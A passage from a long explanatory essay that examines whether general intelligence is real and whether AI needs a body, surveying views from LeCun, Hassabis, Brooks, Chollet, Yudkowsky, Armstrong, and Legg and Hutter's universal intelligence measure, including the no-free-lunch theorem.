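What an SAI is depends heavily on which tasks count as having utility. If only a few scientific problems did, the second half of the definition would add little. If utility covers whatever people find important, an SAI has to be able to learn medicine, plumbing, law, chemistry and whatever becomes important next, as well as everything else humans do, which is a wider range than any human has. Such a system would be more general than we are in the ordinary sense of the word, so the paper has defined general intelligence in the learning sense under another name.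 The paper comes close to acknowledging this by describing its definition as most similar to Chollet's, but it does not call the result general.

LeCun's remarks suggest that much of his disagreement is about terminology. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that he disagreed with the word "general". The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in 2026 he also endorsed a saying, based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know what to do. An ability to deal with unfamiliar situations is hard to describe as skill at particular tasks.

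Hassabis wants many of the same things as LeCun. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, lists what Hassabis thinks present systems lack, including the ability to learn continuously and from only a few examples. Both men would therefore count faster learning as progress, but they disagree about language models. Hassabis thinks these may need one or two more breakthroughs to reach human-level intelligence, while LeCun thinks they will never reach it.

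### Why LeCun wants AI to learn from the world

LeCun's case for learning from the world doesn't depend on his rejection of general intelligence. It starts from the idea that a system can adapt quickly only if it already knows a lot about how things work. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore favour self-supervised learning, because it can learn from any data with some structure, without people labelling examples. They also favour world models, because a system that can predict the results of its actions can plan for new situations.

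LeCun's version of a world model amounts to a function f:

next state = f(present state, action)

To reach a goal, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks one whose predicted result matches the goal. A household robot could use the model to predict that pulling a tablecloth would bring down the glasses, without having to break any first.

LeCun doubts that text contains enough information to build such a model. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he compared a language model's training data with what a small child sees. The model learns from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly 20 megabytes a second, the optic nerve has carried about 10^15 bytes in that time, about 50 times as much. But a count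 of bytes doesn't measure knowledge. An hour of looking at a wall produces as many bytes as an hour in a workshop, and, as Fridman objected, language packs a lot of what people know into few words. The comparison gives some reason to try video, but it can't show that text is insufficient.

LeCun also thinks that language models work in the wrong way. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that all n tokens stay on course is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that checks its work and starts again breaks the second assumption.

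Video is hard to predict in detail. When a camera pans across a room, a model may be able to predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view but not what pattern the carpet will have. A language model handles uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and LeCun says that nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame of a video. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns the video into a summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another part learns to predict the summary of the missing parts of the video. The main risk is that the first part learns to give the same summary for everything, which would be easy to predict but carry no information about the video.

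On this view, AI does not need a body. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but added, "It doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated." He said that many of his colleagues in computer vision think AI needs a body, and that others disagree. At Davos in January 2026, he said that text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence and that "we need the real world." He need not have meant robots, since Kahn reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to develop its world models from video.

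LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta and is its executive chairman, so he stands to gain if people decide that language models are a dead end and world models are the way forward. That is a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake in the company, but it only weakly suggests that he invented the view for business purposes, since he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off.

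Watching video might not be enough, even by LeCun's own account. He says astronomers can predict the planets' movements without touching them, but the kind of world model he wants also has to predict what its own actions will do. Infants of about eight months learn about gravity partly by repeatedly throwing toys off their highchairs. LeCun thinks AI systems should likewise try actions whose results they are unsure of, then correct their models. In that case they would need interaction at some stage as well as video, though they could interact with a simulation.

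Kelly gives bodies a larger role in human thought. He says that we think with our whole bodies, including the nerves of the gut, and that only something very like human tissue could think very much like a human. He concludes that AI in silicon will think differently from us, which he regards as its chief advantage. He never says that it needs a body to develop. He does argue that no mind could cure cancer just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because somebody has to do the experiments. But an AI could propose an experiment and leave the laboratory work to people.

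### A protein specialist and a general-purpose mathematician

Kelly predicts that specialists will beat generalists, and so do Goldfeder and colleagues, whose best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its developers designed and trained it for that purpose, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting protein shapes.

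AI's progress in mathematics is evidence against this view. Kahn reports that advanced AI systems have begun to solve difficult equations and tackle unproved conjectures. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's general-purpose Gemini models, says today's models are strong at mathematics and programming and their reasoning keeps getting more general. Vinyals has an interest in saying so, but LeCun, who expects much less of language models, also accepts that present systems can write code and pass the bar exam.

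This counts against Kelly's Swiss army knife analogy, because systems built for many purposes are doing well in several demanding fields. It also weakens the claim that small errors must ruin any long piece of reasoning by a language model. LeCun could reply that systems which generate many candidate answers and choose among them are no longer pure language models, as he told Manyika. Solving set problems is also only part of mathematics, and Hassabis thinks coming up with an important new conjecture is much harder.

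A general-purpose model's success at mathematics doesn't refute the paper's narrower claim that a specialist would do better with the same resources, because it doesn't show how well a model of the same size would do if its developers trained it only on mathematics. The difference between proteins and mathematics may also come from the data. People write mathematics in text and symbols, which a general-purpose model learns from anyway, whereas skill with language probably helps less with predicting the shape of a protein. Even in science, LeCun hopes for less specialised models, trained on data from many sources and then adapted to a particular experiment for which there is little data.

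A fairer test would compare the predictions of two systems given the same computing power and the same protein data, one trained only on proteins and the other on proteins and much else. If the broader system predicted better, Goldfeder and colleagues could still say that it had formed specialised parts internally, because they allow that a generalist might match a specialist in that way. But their claim would then be about how a capable system is organised, and a system made of specialised parts can still be general in what it does.

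## The view that general intelligence is real, with and without a body

Many researchers think general intelligence is real but disagree about whether it requires a body. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors think language models already have general intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that anyone hoping to build it should start with machines that can move around a room without bumping into things. Both positions depend on the idea that some minds can handle a much wider range of problems than others, and the simplest reason to believe this comes from comparing species.

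### Bees, beavers and people

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, mostly by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but they can learn to do both, and they have also learned to do algebra, perform surgery and fly helicopters. Bees and beavers learn some things too, such as where to find food, but far fewer kinds of things. Evolution can't have shaped people specifically for surgery or flying helicopters, because neither existed while the human brain was evolving. So humans must have some capacity, or set of capacities, for learning many kinds of things, and other animals have less of it.

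Chimpanzees are a closer comparison, since they share most of our DNA and have hands, good eyesight and a complicated social life. Their brains are about a third the size of ours. Humans beat them at many skills that seem unrelated. Those skills probably have hidden parts in common, because it would be a strange coincidence for humans to be better at so many if each depended on a separate ability. A surgeon and a ship's captain, for example, both have to keep a plan in mind, notice when something is going wrong and change the plan.

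This comparison doesn't depend on Hassabis's argument that brains are approximate Turing machines, or on humans being good at everything. People find calculus harder than walking, for example, though walking is harder to build into a machine.

Comparing humans with other animals doesn't settle where the human advantage comes from. It might come from one new mechanism, or from many small improvements and a bigger brain. Some of it comes from language and schools, since nobody raised alone would invent surgery. But a chimpanzee sent to the same schools would not become a surgeon, so the brains must differ as well. The comparison also gives us no way to rank two minds that are each better at different things. Nor does it show what a body contributes, because bees, beavers, chimpanzees and people all have one. At most, it shows that a body isn't enough to produce anything like human breadth.

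### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. According to a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they regard the opposite view as coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They say that because we can't look inside other people's heads, we judge their intelligence by what they say and which problems they can solve, and no single test is decisive. They think we should judge machines the same way.

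The four authors sort the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where all four work. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it can win olympiad gold medals, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields and reason competently about practical and creative matters. At the highest, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which the authors don't require because few humans make them. They think the best language models have reached the lower two levels. As evidence about conversation, Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges thought GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they thought the actual humans were.

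In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that claims like this confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. His objection is strongest when the test questions resemble the training data. High scores are stronger evidence when the problems are new and come from largely unrelated fields. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring wide abilities from a machine's IQ score, but they also say that even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at something obvious, and that such a failure doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence.

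The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to judging people and machines by the same standard. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, other people's conversation convinces us partly because we know they have brains like ours, and we know that engineers built language models. Maudlin also uses the giant look-up table to argue that output alone could never be enough.

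He is right that we should ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. How a machine is built matters a great deal if we want to know whether it thinks the way we do. It matters less for judging how many kinds of problem it can solve, because watching it solve unfamiliar ones is fairly direct evidence of that.

Chen and colleagues use examples to answer the objection that general intelligence requires a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that general intelligence can exist without the ability to move, and that requiring a body is a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI.

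These are good examples of minds that can work without moving much, but a mind might still need a body to develop. Hawking learned to walk, talk and handle objects as a child, long before he became ill. A brain in a vat would presumably have been taken from a person's body. Most people who imagine the alien probably assume it grew up somewhere. A person who had never been able to move would be a better test, although even they could see, hear and get responses from their carers.

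The charge of bias is also doubtful. Will Conner points out on Daily Nous that many people who think intelligence needs a body call some molluscs intelligent, so they can't be requiring a human body. As he understands it, they think intelligence depends on adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Another commenter there, Daniel Story, notices that Chen and colleagues' definition shifts. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling one's own movements is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio can't do it, however clever it is. They could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then they would be excluding the body by choosing which tasks count.

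### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan also think intelligence doesn't need a body, but they agree with Conner that it needs feedback. They argue that it requires grounding and that a digital environment can provide it. They consider what each of their four properties requires.

An agent with motivation prefers some states of its environment to others. A model that only predicts text learns which words tend to follow which, but those patterns don't make any state better than another, so the preference has to come from something outside the symbols. Bruiger would say that only a living thing has preferences of its own. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that an equally difficult goal in a complex digital environment could also call for intelligence. They accept that people would choose the goal, and would count an uncaring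 program that only follows instructions as intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict human text extremely well from its statistical patterns. Understanding causes, however, requires interaction. Someone watching a street may notice that umbrellas and rain go together, but they can find out that umbrellas don't cause rain by opening one on a dry day. A program can do experiments of this sort on a computer by running code and checking the result.

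To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Human ratings can provide the first, and trial and error can provide the second. The paper's examples include AlphaFold and programs that mastered chess and Go. The game programs are better examples than AlphaFold, which is a poor one because it learned mainly from protein structures that people had already worked out in laboratories, not by trial and error.

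Ma and Narayanan conclude that an agent could have all four properties, and so be intelligent, without a body. They justify their choice of properties by arguing that a system with all four would satisfy each of five published definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's. But one of those definitions, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, refers to achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and a system could have all four properties without doing that. A chess program that learns by self-play has a goal, predicts what will follow from its moves, finds out what they cause and improves with experience. It seems to have all four properties, yet it can only play chess. To reach a conclusion about general intelligence, Ma and Narayanan would have to show that a system without a body could have these properties across many kinds of task.

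Ma and Narayanan also say that none of the properties "explicitly" requires a body. However, a property can depend on something its definition doesn't mention. Their definition can show that the idea of an intelligence without a body isn't contradictory, but not that anybody could train one, which depends on what a system can learn from the environments available to it. Someone could get the opposite result by adding skilled movement as a fifth property, and that wouldn't show whether learning algebra requires a body. Ma and Narayanan accept that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

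They consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the real world, and answer it partly with a theorem from signal processing. If a signal contains no frequency above B, then more than 2B evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. People can hear up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a recording with slightly more than 40,000 samples a second can keep everything they could hear. The theorem deals well with the worry that digital data comes in separate steps while reality is continuous. But it only applies to signals that somebody has recorded, and hardly anyone has recorded what it feels like to tighten a screw until it is about to strip, and a recording doesn't change when the learner tries something different.

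Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because it is so hard to build a simulated environment that is complex and consistent enough. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, although enough data and computing power would suffice in principle. Even so, they argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, since an agent that operates online can manage without it. This may be true of an agent whose job is to earn money on the internet. But a mind that didn't know a full glass spills when tipped would lack knowledge people rely on all day, so it would fall short of human breadth.

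### Starting with perception and movement

Brooks thought AI researchers were wrong to start with symbols. The traditional programs of 1990 reasoned with symbols, and their designers expected somebody else to build the vision systems that would eventually supply them. Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis was that, to build an intelligent system, researchers should connect it to the world through sensors and motors and make it get all its knowledge through the sensors, not from typed input. He argued that a robot would need little internal modeling because "the world is its own best model", always complete and up to date, provided the robot looked at the right things often enough.

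The first robot of this kind from Brooks's laboratory, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, which weakened with the square of the distance. The middle layer made the robot wander by choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so. The top layer looked for distant places and headed towards them while the lowest layer went on avoiding obstacles. The lab also built a robot that followed moving things, including a pink plastic flamingo, although nothing in its program represented an object. Brooks hoped that adding further layers to ones that already worked could produce much more intelligent behaviour.

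Brooks supported this hope with an argument from evolution. If we compressed the 3.5 billion years since the first cells into one year, his dates would put fish in early November and writing in the last minute of December 31. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense well enough to survive.

But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty, because most of it passed before there were any animals and evolution has no goal of producing abilities such as writing. Brooks considered another explanation, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his, which was reasonable evidence about the robots of 1990.

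Language models have since become fluent without first learning to move or see, which reverses the order Brooks recommended. They did learn language from people with bodies, as a defender of his view could point out, and perhaps nobody could have made them without such people. But it doesn't follow that the learner needs a body too. Brooks was right that perception and movement are hard to build. Computers mastered chess long before they could handle objects as well as a child does. But that difficulty doesn't make perception and movement prerequisites for everything else.

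In Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists argue that something profound separates systems like ChatGPT from intelligence, despite their fluency. They point out that ChatGPT can now write a sonnet on request, which Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence suggested asking a machine to do. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, had complained more broadly that the design of computers had influenced how researchers imagined thought, when intelligence in living things was completely different. If so, we shouldn't assume that brains work like programs, but programs might still be able to solve the same problems in another way.

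Brooks described his hypothesis as empirical and admitted that his approach, like its rival, rested on vague hopes that its successes would generalise. The unsolved problems he listed included getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together in one robot.

### Dictionaries, babies and dishes

In the same year, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained why symbols might not be enough. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would lead you only to more Chinese words, and you would never find out what any of them refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting some basic words directly to what the senses pick up and defining other words in terms of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

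The zebra example supports both sides. It suggests that a learner could get a large vocabulary from a small amount of direct experience, but the learner must first learn some words through that experience. A program on a server could perhaps ground "file", "password" and "price", but it isn't obvious how it would get from those to "slippery". Harnad's argument also seems to require senses more than limbs.

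In 2005, the psychologist Linda Smith and the cognitive scientist Michael Gasser drew lessons for AI from how infants learn. Babies use several senses at once, learn a little at a time and live in a physical world whose regularities help them. They also explore, respond to other people and eventually learn a language. By exploring, a baby produces its own data. In one experiment, researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, and the baby soon discovers that kicking moves the mobile and kicks more. Babies learn well enough to be worth imitating, but a program without a body can also explore, learn in stages and talk to people. The lessons about the physical world and the senses depend most on a body.

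Benjamin Spiegel's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) argues against trying to reach AGI by training one model on text, images, sound and other kinds of data. Spiegel thinks such a model may learn rules for predicting its data without learning how the world works. Other researchers had found that a network trained on moves from the board game Othello kept track of the position on the board. Spiegel replies that Othello, unlike doing the dishes, can be played with pencil and paper. He says an AGI must also be able to do physical tasks. As with Wozniak's coffee test, a system would need a body to do them but not necessarily to learn about them.

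Tan and Jaiswal's argument has a similar problem. They say that general-purpose robots are probably the most common application people imagine for AGI, and that these robots would have to understand the physical world. They accept that AI already matches humans at some intellectual tasks without a body, but they deny that AGI could emerge without one. The usefulness of robots doesn't support that denial, because developers might train a system without a body and put it into a robot afterwards.

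### Every general mind so far has had a body

In a report written after an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, Fellous and colleagues point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They see the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees as continuous with our own. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role, and hypothesise that it is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

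Humans show that a creature with a body can have general intelligence, but their example leaves open whether something without a body could have it too. Every general mind we know of has had a body, but each has also needed sleep and had parents, and a trait they all share isn't necessarily a requirement. Every good chess player in 1900 had a body, yet computers without bodies later played chess well.

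Evolution works on living things that reproduce, all of which have bodies, so we have no creatures without bodies to compare. The pattern would tell us more if such creatures had existed and none had been intelligent. The octopus helps a little, because its ancestors separated from ours before either had much of a brain. This suggests that complex behaviour evolved more than once, though each time in an animal with a body.

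So the argument needs an explanation of what a body does for a mind. Fellous and colleagues say that an agent which explores its environment learns how the environment responds, that this understanding gives it meaningful rewards and punishments, and that it can use stored experience to plan. This is a good argument for interaction, but a digital agent can also interact, and their report counts simulated bodies as embodiment. *What General Intelligence Requires* suggests that scarcity might matter too, because animals have to think under tight physical limits while AI systems have relatively abundant computing power. The paper leaves open whether AI systems therefore lack part of general intelligence or just have a different kind. The paper also finds convergent evidence that human concepts are grounded in sensing and moving, but a machine might acquire concepts in some other way.

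The report's argument also relies partly on its definition of intelligence, as Ma and Narayanan's opposing argument does. Fellous and colleagues suggest a description close to Bruiger's, in which intelligence is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. This rightly counts the octopus as intelligent, but it excludes every language model, whatever the model can do.

Language models are the first serious candidates for a general mind without a body, so they are an obvious test of the hypothesis. Fellous and colleagues say that these models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. To make this claim testable, they would have to say what a system with the actual kind could do that a system with the simulated kind could not. If the difference is a physical task such as washing dishes, the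 test partly measures whether the system has hands. If the difference is the ability to cope with problems unlike any in the system's training, a system without a body could take the same test. If the two kinds do not differ in ability, no success by a bodiless system could count against the hypothesis.

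## Whether the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence

Some people cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence isn't real. According to the theorem, all learning or search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. They argue that no mind can therefore be better than another at problems in general, so intelligence can only mean skill at some particular kind of problem. Chollet argued this in 2017, and Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task.

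### A café with three dishes

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the theorem in 1996. It concerns a learner that sees the right answers for some cases and must predict the rest. For yes-or-no questions, every learner gets 50 per cent of the unseen cases right on average (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search, in which a program looks for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. On average, any two search methods that never try the same option twice find equally good options after the same number of tries.

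Both averages give every possible problem the same weight. Wolpert's result leaves out the cases the learner has already seen, because the learner could get those right by remembering them.

A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose a café serves three dishes, and each either contains nuts or doesn't, so there are eight possible menus. A learner finds out whether the first two dishes contain nuts and has to predict whether the third does. If the first two dishes match, one rule is to predict that the third will match them, and another is to predict that it won't. Under both rules, the learner predicts no nuts if the first two dishes differ.

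| Nuts in dishes 1 and 2? | Nuts in dish 3? | "Repeat" rule | "Opposite" rule | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong | 1/4 |
| yes, yes | no | wrong | right | 1/12 |
| yes, no | yes | wrong | wrong | 1/12 |
| yes, no | no | right | right | 1/12 |
| no, yes | yes | wrong | wrong | 1/12 |
| no, yes | no | right | right | 1/12 |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right | 1/12 |
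| no, no | no | right | wrong | 1/4 |

Any rule for predicting whether the third dish has nuts is right for four of the eight menus. This is because, whatever the learner finds out about the first two dishes, two menus remain possible, one with nuts in the third dish and one without. Any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

This changes if some menus are more common than others. Suppose many cafés put nuts in everything or in nothing, so that each of those two menus has a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six has 1/12. The "repeat" rule is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the "opposite" rule with probability 4/12 = 1/3. If the all-or-nothing menus never occurred and the other six were equally likely, the two probabilities would swap. Which rule is better therefore depends on which menus are common, and giving them all equal weight is also an assumption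 about that.

In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, one participant argues that no algorithm beats random search on most problems. Arithmetic supports this. If every set of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions is equally likely, any learner has less than one chance in a billion of getting at least 60 per cent of them right, and the chance shrinks further with more questions. The same participant concludes that random search is the only generally intelligent algorithm, if "general" means able to handle every problem. But random search does no better than any other algorithm when all problems count equally, so it is odd to call it intelligent. Another participant replies that nobody could act intelligently in a completely random universe, but that this doesn't matter because we don't live in one.

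### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet used the theorem in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, and so on until AI far surpasses us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that such a process was possible and dangerous, answered much of the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

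Chollet begins with the theorem and concludes from it that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". If intelligence is a way of solving problems, he says, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He adds that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised: a Go program in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. He also argues that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture. According to the essay's summary, which *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence. On this view, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would not get very far.

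Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has little to do with a world that contains patterns. His example is predicting coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads, even after a thousand heads in a row. But few people who had watched those flips would bet on tails at even odds.

He compares several ways of predicting the next flip. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Another uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After M heads and N tails,

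chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This gives 1/2 before any flips, and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well as the fixed predictor on the 73 per cent coin, and it can also learn the bias of any other coin. However, it ignores the order of the flips. If they keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate for heads settles at 1/3 on every flip, while a person sees the pattern and predicts almost perfectly. A theoretical method called Solomonoff induction would do better still. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, but no real computer could carry it out.

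Yudkowsky says that this sort of generality sacrifices some performance, but not much. We can check this for Laplace's rule by measuring performance in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. Compared with a predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance, the rule does about 5 bits worse in total over 1,000 flips with 500 heads, and about 150 bits better over 1,000 flips with 730 heads.

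So some predictors are more general than others. Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed predictor where the fixed predictor succeeds, and it also succeeds in many cases where the fixed predictor fails. Real minds, such as those of people and squirrels, can rarely be ranked this clearly, and Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering.

He also says that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why we can walk on the Moon and they can't. Our bodies are no better suited to the Moon than theirs, and the astronauts had to take their air with them. But people were able to work out how to do that because the laws of physics are the same there as on Earth.

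Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would even learn to move, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes in a movable head. Yudkowsky calls this an empirical question and suspects that adults at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, since people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. Chollet may well be right about the newborn, but a brain with fixed expectations about its own body can still learn chemistry.

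Chollet also pointed to reports that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that children have almost always had other people around them, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. These children's failure shows that human brains rely on other people to develop, but another kind of mind might not.

### Armstrong's more troubling limit

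Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, had already wondered in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* whether a stronger theorem than no-free-lunch might be true. Perhaps a mind that can handle many fields is bound to be hopelessly worse in each of them than a specialist. He calls the no-free-lunch theorems themselves uninteresting, because we only need a mind that performs well in most environments, not all of them. Strictly speaking, no mind performs well in most environments either if every possible environment counts equally, so he presumably means most of the ones that matter.

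His evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had been thinking about general intelligence since 1956, but they had built only narrow systems, such as programs that won at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and cars that could drive but do little else.

Armstrong illustrates the idea by giving minds scores out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. He multiplies the three scores to get a mind's power, so a serious weakness in one area makes the whole mind much less powerful. Suppose it takes the same effort to build minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the best one to build. Armstrong imagines that if we joined it to a (5, 100, 5) mind, the two would interfere with each other and produce (21, 21, 5). That gives a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone, whereas keeping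 the better score in each area would give (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000.

Armstrong invented these numbers to show what a lack of general intelligence could look like, though he still thought general intelligence was possible. The example depends mostly on how badly the parts interfere with each other. One commenter objects that if general learners were so bad at learning a particular field, it would be hard to explain how people became chemical engineers. Armstrong answers that a little understanding and planning may help a lot, and that humans may still be poor general intelligences by an objective measure.

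*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, suggests that people who cite the theorem may really mean what Kelly and Goldfeder's group claim, that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources. The post accepts this claim but points out that it doesn't tell us how large the specialist's advantage is. No program can get more than 100 per cent of its sums right, so a general program with enough resources can eventually catch up at arithmetic. A commenter adds that a chess program gets part of its advantage from opening moves that somebody worked out beforehand. A general program that knew the rules could work them out too, given enough time.

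The theorem doesn't specify the size of the gap between a specialist and a generalist, so people have to measure it. Armstrong's evidence from the history of AI has also weakened. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a few general methods have replaced methods that engineers designed for one field, and how a single kind of neural network, the transformer, now works well on images, language and tables. This is evidence that one learning method can suit many fields, but it is weaker evidence that a single system can handle many tasks, since engineers often train a separate network for each one.

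### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

If equal weights cause the trouble, we could try to find better ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this for every environment that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

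Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

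Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58, and most people would expect 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

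The formula ranks some simple machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can do only one thing. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter allow that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for our senses.

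Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights also make the score depend mostly on environments that very short programs can describe. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play could add no more than 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, and medicine would presumably add far less. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to learn medicine would probably be good at learning simple things too.

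The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K(μ) depends on the machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K(μ). This hardly matters when compressing a large file. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a switch could reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple.

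Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, switching machines can almost reverse the ranking of agents. In one of their example environments, the agent's first action earns it either the highest possible reward forever or nothing forever. Suppose this environment has such a short program on the chosen machine that it carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. Agents then score above 0.999 if they take the right first action and below 0.001 if they don't, whatever else they can do.

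Leike and Hutter use similar constructions to show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. They also show that for any computer program that acts as an agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could.

A short translation program doesn't prevent this, because even ten extra bits, which are negligible in a large file, change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Bad starting assumptions can also do more lasting harm to an agent than to a predictor. Someone who predicts the weather wrongly finds out the next day, but an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster will never open it and discover the mistake.

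Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. We could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Somebody still has to choose the weights, so simplicity doesn't give us a neutral ranking of minds across all computable environments. Some choices are still more reasonable than others, because we have good evidence that most first moves in life don't lead to permanent bliss or permanent misery.

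### Choosing the problems openly

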